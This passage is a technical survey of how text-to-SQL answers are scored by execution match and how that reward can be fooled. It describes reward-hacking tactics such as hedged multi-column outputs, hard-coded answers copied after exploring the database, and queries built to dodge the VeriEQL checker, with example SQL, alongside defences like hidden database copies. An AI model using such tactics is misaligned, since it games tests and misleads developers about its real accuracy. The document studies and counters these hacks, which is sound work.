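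Zhu and colleagues use list-based grading for ranked lists, such as the top five products by quantity ordered. Every cell has to match the reference at the same position. This catches a list in the wrong order, but it can also reject a correct one if two products tie. They keep set comparison for other questions, even though their audit found that many of the queries it rewards are not equivalent to the reference.

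Ties also cause problems when a question asks for "the most" or "the oldest". Renggli and colleagues counted 335 reference queries (15%) in Spider's test set that sort the rows and keep only the first few. Almost none of the questions they sampled made clear that all tied rows should appear. Zhu and colleagues rewrote such references to return every tied row. That suits "Name the movies with the most ratings", but Renggli and colleagues consider it only one of several options for "Who is the oldest person?" Another is to tell the model to break ties at random and have the scorer accept any of the tied rows.

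### Empty results

An empty result matches an empty reference result, regardless of what either query was written to find. Zhu and colleagues point out that `SELECT 1 WHERE False` gets full reward if the reference returns nothing, so they changed filter conditions until every question had a non-empty answer.

An empty reference result is often a sign that the reference query is wrong. Renggli and colleagues found 25 empty results in Spider's test set and judged 21 of the reference queries that produced them to be wrong. On those 21 questions, a correct query may score 0, while a query that returns nothing scores 1.

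Marking every empty result wrong would be too harsh, at least on Spider. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports that empty results were correct 6.5% and 3.2% of the time in two runs on BIRD, but 73.0% on Spider. The Spider figure covers just 37 answers, and it may be too high if the labelling counted a match between two empty results as correct. Hassanzadeh and colleagues offer a separate accuracy score that excludes empty results.

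### Extra columns in Spider 2.0

Spider 2.0 passes a query if every required column of the reference result appears anywhere in the query's output, even if the output has additional columns. Lei and colleagues adopted this rule because questions often do not specify which columns to return. For a report on the year-to-date performance of seven stocks, for example, their script checks only the ticker and the change in price. They say that the rule rejects far fewer correct queries without accepting more wrong ones, and that a model would find it hard to exploit the system because the expected values take so much work to compute.

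A model can still exploit the rule by returning several candidate answers. Suppose a user asks what each customer spent in 2025 without saying whether to include delivery fees. This query returns both totals:

```sql
SELECT customer, SUM(price), SUM(price + fee)
FROM orders WHERE year = 2025 GROUP BY customer
```

If the comparison ignores extra columns, a query that returns each possible total in its own column passes whichever total the annotator chose, but the user has to work out which column is the answer. If a question has three unclear quantities with two equally likely readings each, a query that picks one reading of each passes one time in eight, while a query that returns all six columns always passes.

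If this rule were the training reward, GRPO would favour such hedging, because a hedged query scores higher on average than one that commits to an interpretation. By contrast, a query missing `DISTINCT` only ties with the correct query under set comparison. Lei and colleagues' evidence comes from the systems they tested, and a model trained on the rule might behave differently.

Their argument about difficulty is strongest for long results, because extra columns do not help if the query returns the wrong rows. It is weaker for single numbers, because each column can apply its own filter. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* uses the same column rule and allows numbers to differ by 0.01, and at least half of its reference results have three rows or fewer. If the answer is one number between 0 and 1, a query could return fifty constants as columns (0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99), and one of them would always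 be close enough.

The published definition also checks each column separately. If the code ignores row order within each column, a query could swap Ana's and Ben's totals and still pass, because each column would contain the right values.

Lei and colleagues announced in October 2025 that they had fixed a problem in the scoring scripts and updated the affected leaderboard entries. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc*, published in July 2026, still describes Spider 2.0-Snow's scoring rule as tolerating extra columns.

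### Setting the rules for each question

Renggli and colleagues recommend choosing the relaxations separately for each question, or storing several acceptable reference queries. Spider 2.0 does some of this already, with settings for which columns to check and whether row order matters. Defog's open-source evaluation tool lets annotators put alternative columns in curly brackets, so `SELECT {id,user_name} FROM users` accepts the ID, the name or both. This allows harmless variation without accepting arbitrary extra columns.

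Accounting for every acceptable query is laborious because the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of unclear points, and annotators have to notice each point. Hassanzadeh and colleagues offer a less laborious option for columns, replacing the generated query's `SELECT` clause with the reference's before running the query. The score then reflects the rest of the query but no longer tests whether the model chose the right columns.

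How lenient the comparison should be also depends on what the score is for. Zeng, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Taming SQL Complexity* that in business software, rejecting a useful query can be worse than accepting one with a minor flaw. This leniency is reasonable for judging a finished system but riskier in a training reward.

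## Wrong queries that return the right result on one database

Even a perfect comparator can only compare the results that two queries return on one database. Execution match therefore gives full marks to a wrong query that returns the same result as the reference query on that database, though the two would differ on other data.

### What execution match assumes

Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every valid instance, meaning every set of rows that the schema allows. For a generated query *y* and a reference query *y\**:

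$$y \equiv y^* \iff \mathrm{exec}(y, D) = \mathrm{exec}(y^*, D) \ \text{ for every valid } D$$

Execution match tests equivalence on only one instance, the database *D*<sub>0</sub> that comes with the benchmark. A score of 0 is conclusive, ties aside, because one disagreement proves that the queries are not equivalent. A score of 1 is weaker evidence. To treat it as proof, a developer has to assume that *D*<sub>0</sub> contains rows that expose the mistake in any wrong query the model writes.

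Developers cannot simply test whether two queries are equivalent instead of comparing their results on one database. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *SpotIt* that no program can decide equivalence for every pair of SQL queries.

### How a wrong query gets lucky

Rai and colleagues give an example from their synthetic shop databases. The question was how many distinct customers bought a grocery product in 2025. Their agent, a small language model that can run queries before it answers, counted distinct orders instead.

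| | Original database | Resampled copy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers with one order | 10 | 10 |
| Buyers with several orders | none | 2, with five orders between them |
| Distinct customers (reference query) | 10 | 12 |
| Distinct orders (agent's query) | 10 | 15 |

On the original database, each buyer had placed one order, so both counts were 10 and the agent earned full reward. The copy has two repeat buyers, which exposes the mistake.

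A query with a missing filter can pass in the same way, as the dropped-filter query did in a shop where every order was paid. A query with an unnecessary filter can also pass. *FLEX* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a query for the student with the highest score that considers only students under 19. It returns the right name because the database has no older students.

Joins can multiply rows. Suppose a user wants the total value of all orders that customers have paid for, and the shop keeps payments in a separate table:

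```sql
SELECT SUM(o.total) FROM orders AS o JOIN payments AS p ON p.order_id = o.id
```

The join produces one row per payment. If Ana and Ben each make one payment, for orders of 30 and 50, the sum is 80, which is correct. If Ben pays in two instalments, his order appears twice and the sum becomes 130.

A query can also aggregate at the wrong level. Thinking Machines describes a question about the average amount a customer named Lucas Wyldbore spends on book orders. The reference query adds up each order and averages the totals, while the generated query averages the prices of single items. The results match because each of his orders contains one item. If his only order contained two books, priced at 10 and 20, the reference query would return 30 and the generated query 15.

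A query that omits a necessary `DISTINCT` can also return the right result by chance. Set comparison never catches this error because it ignores duplicate rows, and a stricter comparator can miss it too if the data has no repeats. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) reports a case like this, and another in which a query merged two lists and removed repeats when it should have kept them.

When the reference result is empty, any query that returns nothing passes. A wrong count can also pass. If nobody ordered anything in 2026, a count of that year's paid orders and a count of its cancelled orders both return 0. Rai and colleagues therefore discarded every question whose reference answer was empty, consisted only of missing values, or was a single 0.

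To find out which mistakes get through, they generated 1,814 buggy variants of correct queries and scored them on databases of 50 customers, with a comparator that counts repeated rows. Here are some of the 13 types:

| What the wrong query does | Queries tested | Paid in full |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores corrections to invoices | 75 | 69.3% |
| Ignores refunds | 77 | 54.5% |
| Does not filter by order status | 348 | 39.7% |
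| Multiplies rows in a join | 208 | 30.3% |
| Leaves out a needed `DISTINCT` | 203 | 28.6% |
| Counts orders instead of customers | 134 | 24.6% |
| Averages over items instead of orders | 77 | 2.6% |

The mistakes at the top involve events that happen to only some orders, so a small set of orders may not include any of those events. Averaging over items almost always failed here, probably because most of these synthetic orders contain several items, but the same mistake passed in the Wyldbore example. How often a type of mistake passes therefore depends heavily on the data, and a rate measured on one database may not hold on another.

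The problem is older than text-to-SQL. In *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, Pasupat and Liang (2016) trained programs to answer questions about Wikipedia tables. One question was where an athlete last finished first. A program that picks the row with the longest time also returns the right answer, Thailand. They called such programs "spurious logical forms". *From Language to Programs* (2017) uses the term "spurious programs" and warns that they teach a model the wrong meaning for words. Pasupat and Liang found about 25,000 programs per question that returned the right answer, and ruled out 92.1% of the spurious ones by running them on altered tables. Because they had no reference queries, people had to work out the right answer for each altered table. In text-to-SQL, the reference query can supply it automatically.

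### How often execution match is fooled

Published rates range from 0.24% to 38.4%, largely because they measure different things.

| Measured by | Share of what? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Rewarded queries in a training run that are not equivalent to the reference | 28.8–38.4% |
| Klopfenstein and colleagues | Passing answers from ten BIRD systems that are not equivalent to the reference | 14–19% |
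| Rai and colleagues | Passing answers from eight Spider systems that fail on another database | 8.1–14.9% |
| Rai and colleagues | Buggy queries that pass, by number of customers in the database | 29.2% (50), 0.8% (500), 0.24% (5,000) |

The last row gives the chance that a wrong query passes. The others give the chance that a passing query is wrong, which also depends on how good the model is. Suppose a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly, every correct query passes, and a share *f* of the wrong ones also pass. The share of passing queries that are wrong is then

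$$q = \frac{(1-a)f}{a + (1-a)f}$$

If *f* is 29.2%, *q* is 3% for a model that answers 90% of questions correctly, 16% for one that answers 60%, and 41% for one that answers 30%. A passing answer is therefore much more likely to be wrong if it comes from a weak model than from a strong one. This fits the results of Rai and colleagues on Spider, where 18–28% of their own small models' passing answers failed on another database.

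While developing a system called ReViSQL, Zhu and colleagues trained Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, for 300 steps. They checked the rewarded queries with VeriEQL, a program that searches for a small database on which two queries return different results. It found such a database for an average of 32.8% of the rewarded queries, and this rate did not fall as training went on.

Thinking Machines' conclusion that "nearly one time in three, the reward reinforced the wrong query" goes a little further than the measurement. Two queries may disagree only on a database that the schema allows but that could never occur in practice. Some of the disagreements may also be false, because Zhu and colleagues simplified every column to either a whole number or text. When Klopfenstein and colleagues reran the disagreements from their own version of VeriEQL in a real database, 4–7% disappeared. They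 also note that equivalence checkers usually count repeated rows. The training reward ignored repeats for most questions, so some of the 32.8% may be queries missing a `DISTINCT`, which the reward could not have caught on any database.

Other limits lower the figure. VeriEQL cannot handle every SQL feature, and each check was limited to 30 seconds and at most two rows per table. The row limit probably matters least, because Klopfenstein and colleagues found many more disagreements with two rows than with one, but few new ones beyond three.

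As a model improves, *a* rises, so *q* should fall unless *f* rises too. The rate stayed flat, so either a growing share of the remaining mistakes did not change the result on the database, or a steady part of the 32.8% was never a mistake. The published figures do not show which.

Klopfenstein and colleagues obtained the SQL queries that ten systems from the BIRD leaderboard wrote for 1,533 questions. They then counted a query as correct only if they found no database, with up to five rows per table, on which its result differed from the reference query's. Accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 points, meaning that 14–19% of the queries that had passed now failed, and the top system dropped to third place.

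They then read 50 of that system's rejected answers. The reference query was wrong in more than half of them, the system was wrong in only 26%, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. One question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a protein. The annotator's reference query tries to exclude two normal readings with `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`, but the database treats the standalone `'+-'` as false, so the query excludes only `'-'`. By luck, it still returns the same birth date as the correct query.

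If those 50 answers are typical, only about 5% of the system's passing answers were wrong. Bad references should account for less of the 32.8%, because Zhu and colleagues had corrected those in their training data.

Klopfenstein and colleagues also ran a small test on Spider 2.0. VeriEQL could process only 61% of the 46 passing answers from a model called OmniSQL and 51% of the 57 from GPT-5. It found disagreements for 16 of the OmniSQL answers and 8 of the GPT-5 answers.

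Rai and colleagues took eight systems' published answers to Spider questions and reran the passing ones on extra databases that Zhong and colleagues had built for Spider. The share that failed ranged from 67 of 826 for Graphix to 124 of 833 for Claude. Rai and colleagues call these shares upper bounds on the share of wrong queries, because some failures come from ties or ambiguous reference queries, but the extra databases can also miss mistakes.

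The three lowest shares belong to systems fine-tuned on Spider's training data. These systems may make fewer mistakes of this kind, or they may just have learned to resolve ambiguous questions the way Spider's annotators do.

**Database size.** A larger database exposes more mistakes because it gives each one more chances to show. If a share *p* of records would expose a mistake and the question reads *n* records, the chance that none of them does is roughly

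$$(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 5%, that comes to 60% for 10 records and 0.6% for 100. The drop from 29.2% to 0.8% in the synthetic shops follows a similar pattern.

The chance that a wrong query returns the right result depends on how many records the question covers, which can be few even in a huge database. BIRD's databases average about 350 megabytes, but the question about Lucas Wyldbore covers only one customer's orders. Rai and colleagues make the same point about questions that filter to one city, year or category. A larger database also does not help if the same pattern holds throughout the data. For example, if a shop sells only one item per order, averaging over items will always give the right answer.

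### Hard-coded answers

The mistakes so far come from genuine attempts to compute the answer. A model that can run queries before it answers has another option, because it can look up the result and copy it. For the grocery question, it could submit either of these:

```sql
SELECT 10

SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers
WHERE id IN (3, 8, 11, 14, 20, 21, 27, 33, 40, 46)
```

The shorter query returns a hard-coded 10. The longer one counts only ten customers whose identifiers the model copied from an earlier result, though it looks more legitimate because it reads a table. Both will still return 10 after an eleventh customer buys groceries.

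Developers have good reason to let models explore the database, because models can see how a column stores its values. The system built by Chen and colleagues became less accurate without this ability. Zhu and colleagues allow up to five turns with the database and show the model the first 50 rows of each result. The row limit makes a long list hard to copy in full, but many questions have a single number or name as their answer.

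Rai and colleagues tested 2,839 queries written to cheat, and 54.1% earned full reward on one database. That rate depends mostly on how many of each type they tested. The 1,302 queries that hard-coded the answer and the 235 that used row identifiers all passed. The other 1,302 returned empty results and all failed, because no reference answer was empty.

A larger database can expose more mistaken queries, but it does not catch hard-coded answers, because the model writes them after looking at the data. Rai and colleagues tried a single database of 150 customers, three times the usual size. The share of buggy queries that passed fell to 7.8%, but every hard-coded answer still passed. To catch hard-coded answers, the scorer has to use data that the model has not seen, such as a hidden copy of the database with different rows.

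There is little evidence on how often models hard-code answers on their own. Rai and colleagues found no examples in the 48 wrong attempts they read, but they had prompted the model not to hard-code values.

### EmergenceAI's audit of Spider 2.0

The best-documented case on a public benchmark is in *Spider2 Under the Microscope*, in which staff at the company EmergenceAI examined all 32 answers from a Spider 2.0-Snow evaluation that did not exactly match the reference results. They attribute 28 of the mismatches to the benchmark, mostly because live data had changed since the maintainers saved the reference results. This conclusion favors the system under test. They attribute the other four to errors by the system, one of which was a query with hard-coded values.

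The audit can't show how common hard-coding is, because all 32 answers it covered had failed to match, and a successful hard-coded answer would have matched. EmergenceAI argues more broadly that Spider 2.0 scores results, not how a system obtained them, and that the benchmark's existing checks for hard-coding are limited.

The company also released a corrected version of the benchmark, and the documentation for EmergenceAI's *Spider2-E* explains its new check. The script gives 0 to two kinds of query:

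- a query with no `FROM` clause, which therefore reads no table
- a query with a `CASE` expression (SQL's if-then rule) that maps at least two constants to text answers of 20 or more characters

EmergenceAI reports no known false alarms from the `CASE` rule across the original 547 questions. But both rules are easy to get around. `SELECT 10 FROM customers LIMIT 1` has a `FROM` clause, but its answer is still hardcoded, and the query with ten customer identifiers breaks neither rule. EmergenceAI had tried checking for suspicious lists of values and for constants that also appear in the reference result. It dropped both checks because legitimate queries often filter on long lists of codes, such as industry or medical codes, and the script could not distinguish these queries from ones that hardcode the answer.

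The new script also accepts an empty result when the reference result is empty, whereas the original marked every empty result wrong. This is fairer to correct queries, but on such questions it also gives credit to any query that returns nothing.

On Spider 2.0, a system may not need to explore the database to find the answers, because Lei and colleagues published the reference results in December 2024 so that teams could score themselves. A team that wants a place on the leaderboard still has to submit its method for official validation. Lei and colleagues also recommend that teams using their standard agent submit result files instead of SQL, which leaves no query for a script to inspect.

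When data changes, hard-coded answers can have an advantage over queries that compute the answer. The original benchmark compares each query's result with a saved file. For one question about an online shop's oldest female users, the count has risen from 465 to 467 since the maintainers saved the file. A query that computes the count now fails, while `SELECT 465` would pass. EmergenceAI removed this question and 19 others whose data had changed.

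## Stricter checks: more databases, equivalence provers and model judges

A wrong query that returns the same result as the reference on one database will usually return a different result on some other database. A scorer can run both queries on more databases, have a program search for a database where their results differ, or ask a language model whether the generated query answers the question.

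### Distilled test suites

The oldest of these checks is the set of extra databases that Zhong and colleagues built for Spider. A generated query passes only if it returns the reference result on every database in the set. The hard part is choosing the databases before anyone knows which mistakes a model will make. Zhong and colleagues do it in three steps:

1. Make "neighbours" of the reference query by changing one thing at a time, such as a constant, a comparison operator or a column name, or by deleting a piece. A reference query has 94 neighbours on average.
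2. Generate 1,000 random databases for each schema. Their columns hold random numbers and strings, mixed with the constants in the reference query and close variants of them, such as 2024 and 2026 for 2025.
3. Go through the databases one by one, and keep a database only if it separates the reference from a neighbour that no database kept so far could separate.

One neighbour of the shop query drops `status = 'paid'`. Only a database with an unpaid order from 2025 can distinguish it from the original, so the procedure will keep such a database.

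Spider's original databases left 5% of the neighbours unexposed, and the 1,000 random databases left less than 1%. Some of the remaining neighbours were equivalent to the correct query. For example, requiring a group to have more than one row is the same as requiring its row count not to be 1, because a group always has at least one row. Zhong and colleagues also read 100 model answers on which their test suite and exact set match disagreed, and the test suite was right every time. That sample could not include wrong queries that both scores accepted.

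The score is still only an upper bound on accuracy, because a wrong query can pass every database in the suite. The random data is built around the reference query, so it may lack the values needed to expose a model's mistake. Suppose a question asks for all orders and a model adds `status != 'cancelled'`. Random strings will almost never spell "cancelled", so unless a reference query for that schema uses the word, the filter removes nothing and the query passes. Unneeded status filters were the most common error in the lucky matches that Rai and colleagues read.

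Random data also works badly for reference queries with many conditions. *Searching for Better Database Queries in the Outputs of Semantic Parsers* (2022) points out that few random rows will meet all the conditions at once, so the reference often returns an empty table, a zero or a missing value. The paper proposes first looking for a database on which the reference returns something, then testing whether the neighbours return different results on it.

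### Databases built for one query or one question

Newer tools construct the data they need. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the reference query's plan, the sequence of operations the database will carry out. It lists the cases each operation should encounter, such as a row with no match in a join or a row that fails a filter. A constraint solver then creates rows that produce those cases.

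One of their examples is a question about the number of schools in a county. The reference query uses `COUNT(School)`, which skips rows with no school name, while the generated query uses `COUNT(CDSCode)`. On a generated three-row table with one name missing, the reference query returns 2 and the generated query returns 3.

ParSEval handles this example, but missing values were among its weaker points in an outside test. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (An and Rigger, 2026) collected 1,111 pairs of queries from Spider and BIRD that at least one of three tools had shown to differ. ParSEval detected the difference in 80% of the pairs that differed in a join but only 61% of those that differed in how they treat missing values.

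*SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) generates data from the question instead of the reference query. One language model picks the tables and columns the question seems to involve, and another fills them with rows. A third scores the result from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including valid keys and variety, and a low average triggers another attempt. A generated query must match the reference on both the original database and the new one.

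This lowered the accuracy of ten systems by roughly 3 to 14 points. GPT-5.4 fell the most, from 40.0% to 25.9% on Spider 2.0. Data from a single prompt to the same model lowered GPT-5.4's score by 12.6 points, so most of that fall did not depend on the three-stage design. But on BIRD, the three-stage design roughly doubled the drop.

Some of the lost points may come from correct queries. The third model accepts a database based on its average score, so one with broken keys could be accepted if it scores well on the other qualities. On such a database, two queries that are equivalent under the schema's rules can return different results. The generated data can also fail to expose wrong queries. The reference query returned an empty result on 18% of the databases generated for BIRD, and a wrong query passes on those databases if it also returns nothing.

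*SQLoom* (2026) stays closer to real data by altering a sample of the original database. Its generator duplicates rows under new keys, shifts values to the edge of a query's conditions, or adds rows such as a second order for the same customer. It keeps the altered database only if the data still satisfies the schema's constraints and the two queries now return different results.

### The hidden-copy audit

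Rai and colleagues measured how many cheating queries pass, which the work above does not. They took the 1,814 buggy variants and 2,839 hacks (queries written to cheat) from their single-database test and rescored them on extra databases. They also scored 2,847 correct queries for the same 1,302 questions.

Their reward runs the final query on the original database *D*<sub>0</sub> and on *K* hidden copies, usually two, and pays only if every result matches:

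$$R(y) = \prod_{k=0}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{exec}(y, D_k) = \mathrm{exec}(y^*, D_k)\big]$$

The model can explore *D*<sub>0</sub> but never sees the copies. A program makes each copy by applying one edit to the rows that the question covers.

An answer-changing edit alters the correct answer, for instance by adding customers who bought groceries in 2025, so a query that states the old answer as a constant fails. An answer-preserving edit adds rows that make a careless query return the wrong result, while the correct answer stays the same. For example, splitting a payment into two instalments exposes a query whose join repeats an order for each payment, and adding cancelled orders exposes a query with no status filter. The reward needs both kinds of edit because hard-coded answers pass every answer-preserving one.

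Rai and colleagues chose copies in two ways. Blind selection takes one random copy of each kind. Informed selection takes up to three copies, chosen because they expose the buggy variants already known for that type of question. The blind figures are the fairer guide because a developer does not know in advance which mistakes a model will make.

| Databases | Comparator | Buggy queries paid in full | Hacks paid in full | Correct queries rejected |
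|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | ignores repeated rows | 37.5% | 54.1% | 0 |
| Original only | counts repeated rows | 29.5% | 54.1% | 0 |
| Original and blind copies | ignores repeated rows | 27.2% | 1.9% | 0 |
| Original and blind copies | counts repeated rows | 16.8% | 1.9% | 0 |
| Original and informed copies | counts repeated rows | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0 |

The copies work very well against hacks. None of the 1,302 hard-coded answers passed with blind copies. The 54 hacks that survived were lists of row identifiers, which passed because the answer-changing copy left the relevant identifiers unchanged. For example, if a copy changes how much ten customers spent but not who they are, a query that lists those ten customers still adds up the right rows.

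Against honest mistakes the gain is smaller. Rai and colleagues had set themselves the target of halving the share of buggy queries paid in full, and they cut it by 43%. Each copy contains one edit, so a copy with instalment payments does nothing to expose a query that ignores refunds. The results for single mistakes vary accordingly:

| What the wrong query does | Paid on the original | Paid with blind copies |
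|---|---|---|
| Includes customers who never ordered | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Ignores refunds | 54.5% | 37.7% |
| Ignores corrections to invoices | 69.3% | 36.0% |
| Does not filter by order status | 39.7% | 25.6% |
| Leaves out a needed `DISTINCT` | 28.6% | 7.4% |

For catching unintentional mistakes, the comparator matters almost as much as the hidden database copies. Counting repeated rows on the original database alone lowers the share of buggy queries that are rewarded to 29.5%, close to the 27.2% achieved by using hidden copies with a comparator that ignores repeats. A developer who adds hidden databases but keeps BIRD's set comparison, which ignores repeats, therefore loses much of the benefit.

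Rai and colleagues tested whether the copies worked only because the same people had designed the mistakes and the edits. They used a second generator that used no information about the types of mistake. It resampled customers, cloned some under new identifiers and shuffled order statuses. It did about as well, with 17.2% of buggy queries and 2.3% of hacks receiving full reward. General-purpose edits can still miss a whole class of mistakes. Queries with wrong date limits passed 92.1% of the time until Rai and colleagues added a copy that moved orders to the first and last days of the year and to dates just outside it, which cut the figure to 32.9%.

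The zero in the last column needs more caution. Rai and colleagues kept a question only if its reference query agreed with a separately written program on every database, and if alternative versions of the reference returned the same result. They also removed questions whose answers depended on row order. After that screening, correct queries had little chance of failing. Public benchmarks have many wrong references and many ties, so hidden copies would probably reject some correct queries there.

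The copies add only about a millisecond of computing time per rollout. In Rai and colleagues' training runs, however, models trained on the stricter reward mostly did not learn more.

### What an equivalence checker can prove

Testing on more databases can never prove that two queries are equivalent. A program that tried larger and larger databases would eventually find a difference if one existed, but it would never stop if the queries were equivalent.

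No program can decide equivalence for every pair of SQL queries. In 1950 the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether some finite structure makes it true. Any such statement can be written as a SQL query that returns a row exactly when the database's tables make the statement true. If no database does, that query is equivalent to one that always returns nothing. A program that could decide equivalence for all SQL queries could therefore also solve the problem that Trakhtenbrot proved unsolvable.

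VeriEQL, the checker that Zhu and colleagues used to measure false positive rewards, avoids the problem by limiting the size of the database. He, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *VeriEQL*, describe how it works. Here are the steps for the shop's reference query and the query that drops the status filter, with a limit of one row per table:

1. VeriEQL sets up a table with one row whose values are unknowns, say *x* for the year and *s* for the status. The row may also be absent.
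2. It writes the schema's rules as formulas, for instance that the order's identifier cannot be missing.
3. It does the same for the queries. The reference returns the row if *x* = 2025 and *s* = 'paid'. The other query returns it if *x* = 2025.
4. A solver looks for values that obey the rules and make the two results differ. Here *x* = 2025 and *s* = 'cancelled' will do.

If the solver finds such values, they form a counterexample, a small database on which the queries return different results. If the solver proves that none exist, the queries are equivalent on every database with at most that many rows per table. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) points out that using a solver does not extend this guarantee to larger databases.

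With the limit of two rows that Zhu and colleagues used, no customer can have three orders, so a query for customers with more than three orders returns the same results as one for customers with at least three. This matters less in their reward because VeriEQL only checks queries that have already matched on the real database. The mistake passes both checks if no real customer has exactly three orders.

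In tests by He and colleagues, VeriEQL reached a verdict on 77% of 24,455 pairs of queries, mostly from the programming site LeetCode. Earlier checkers of the same type reached one on less than 2%. Text-to-SQL queries are harder for VeriEQL in some respects, because it represents text and dates as whole numbers and has almost no rules for the functions that act on them. Klopfenstein and colleagues added rules for text and dates, storing a date as a year, month and day. Among the BIRD answers that had passed the official test, this raised the share VeriEQL could process from about 85% to about 95%.

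An and Rigger report two more serious problems. The first is false alarms, which are counterexamples on which the real database returns the same result for both queries. These made up 0.6% to 24.4% of verdicts from VeriEQL and two similar tools, depending on the benchmark. Ties were the main cause, because a formula does not capture which of the tied rows the database will return.

The second problem is that these tools can miss differences without warning. VeriEQL judged a query that filters on `name = 'a'` to be equivalent to one that filters on `name = 'a' OR name2 = 'b'`, although a single row can make their results differ. Of the 1,111 differing pairs, VeriEQL caught 89% of those involving `DISTINCT` and 59% of those involving joins, but only 14% of those involving text. An and Rigger recommend that such tools return "unknown" when they encounter something they do not model.

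Their own tool, SQLWitness, searches for differences between two queries instead of trying to prove them equivalent. It builds many tiny databases from a few values and runs both queries on them with the real database software. The values include missing values and the constants in both the generated and reference queries, so "cancelled" would appear in the data if the model's query filtered on it. SQLWitness takes 0.12 seconds per pair on average and found more than 90% of the differences that VeriEQL and ParSEval found on Spider and BIRD, plus many that they missed. However, it never generates negative numbers unless a query contains one, so it cannot tell sorting by longitude from sorting by its absolute value.

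### ReViSQL's penalty of 0.2

Zhu and colleagues put VeriEQL into the training reward of their ReViSQL system. Leaving aside small deductions for ignoring the benchmark's hints, a query earns

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if its result differs from the reference result} \\ 0.8 & \text{if the results match but VeriEQL finds a counterexample} \\ 1 & \text{if the results match and VeriEQL finds none} \end{cases}$$

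The last case includes queries that VeriEQL cannot process or does not finish in time.

Zhu and colleagues say they give queries that VeriEQL rejects a reward of 0.8 rather than 0 because VeriEQL can time out or meet operators it does not support. That is an odd reason, because queries that cause those problems already get a reward of 1. A better reason is that VeriEQL could wrongly reject a correct query, in which case a reward of 0.8 seems to do less harm than a reward of 0.

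Whether 0.2 is enough to change what the model learns depends on the other rollouts for the same question, because GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the rest of its group. The next table shows this for groups of 16, the size Zhu and colleagues use, calculated with the GRPO formula they give. Each group contains four lucky matches that VeriEQL has caught. The last three columns show the advantage of a lucky match when its reward is 1, 0.8 or 0.

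| Other rollouts in the group | Earns 1 | Earns 0.8 | Earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 correct | 0.00 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| 8 correct, 4 with the wrong result | +0.58 | +0.24 | −1.00 |
| 12 with the wrong result | +1.73 | +1.73 | 0.00 |

The small penalty works as well as a full one on questions the model usually gets right, because dividing by the standard deviation scales any gap between two rewards to the same size. If the model never gets a question right, the penalty has no effect, and training reinforces the lucky match as strongly as if it were correct.

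In between, a caught lucky match still has a positive advantage whenever the group has more than one wrong result for every four correct queries. Correct queries have a larger advantage (+0.73 in the middle row), so training still favors them over lucky matches. As wrong results become rarer, lucky matches become the lowest-scoring rollouts in the group, and training discourages them. A penalty of 0.2 should therefore be enough for a strong model on most questions, but too little on hard questions, where the model has the most to gain from lucky matches.

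The same arithmetic weakens the case for a mild penalty. If 15 rollouts earn 1 and the sixteenth earns 0.8 because VeriEQL wrongly rejects it, that correct query has an advantage of −3.87, the same as if it had earned 0. A reward of 0.8 protects a falsely rejected query only when other rollouts in the group score 0. A version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation would keep the penalty small in every group.

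Queries that VeriEQL cannot check could also become a refuge. The query with the dropped filter would earn 0.8 as it stands, but 1 if it used a window function, which computes a value for each row from a set of related rows and which VeriEQL does not support:

```sql
SELECT customer FROM orders WHERE year = 2025
ORDER BY ROW_NUMBER() OVER (ORDER BY id)
```

The second line does nothing useful. A query complicated enough to make VeriEQL time out would also earn 1. A model could accidentally find queries that VeriEQL cannot check, since the original version could not process 13% to 16% of the passing BIRD answers that Klopfenstein and colleagues checked. On Spider 2.0, window functions appeared in 53% of the queries that even their extended version could not handle.

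The incentive is limited, though, because avoiding a VeriEQL verdict adds at most 0.2 to the reward for a wrong query that happens to return the right result, and nothing to the reward for a correct one. There is no published evidence of a model learning to do this. Developers could watch for it by checking whether the share of rewarded queries on which VeriEQL returns no verdict rises during training. They could also send those queries to a tool such as SQLWitness, which has no unsupported operators because it runs the queries directly.

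Zhu and colleagues removed the penalty only together with the deductions for ignoring hints, so their comparison does not show how much VeriEQL contributed to the full recipe's gain.

### Model judges

Test suites, hidden copies and VeriEQL all treat the reference query as correct. When it is wrong, a stricter check can reject correct queries that a looser one would pass. Klopfenstein and colleagues found 36 BIRD questions on which all ten systems had passed the official test but differed from the reference on another database. They judged the reference to be at fault in 31 cases, the question to be ambiguous in three and the systems to be wrong in two.

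A language model that reads the question can detect such errors. In FLEX, Kim, Jeon and colleagues gave a model the question, its context and a detailed list of criteria, and asked whether the generated query was correct. Agreement with human experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.62 for execution match and 0.87 for FLEX, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Systems scored 2.6 points higher on average under FLEX than under execution match, mainly because FLEX accepted correct queries that execution match had rejected because of annotation problems.

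A judge can also apply standards that are hard to program, such as the looser equivalence that Zeng and colleagues accept in business software. But a model trained on the judge's scores could learn how much error the judge tolerates.

Alrashed and colleagues, at Google, designed two checks that need no reference query. In a round-trip critique, a model translates the query back into a question, which a model then compares with the original question. The query with the dropped filter would be translated as "Which customers placed an order in 2025?", which no longer mentions payment. In synthetic execution, a model invents a small database, works out from the question what the answer should be, and compares that with what the query returns. If the invented data includes a cancelled order from Dee, this comparison also exposes the dropped filter.

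These checks flagged only 64% of the errors a strong text-to-SQL system made. The judge is a fresh copy of a model that is not shown how the query was written, which stops it from repeating the generator's reasoning, but it can still misread an ambiguous question in the same way.

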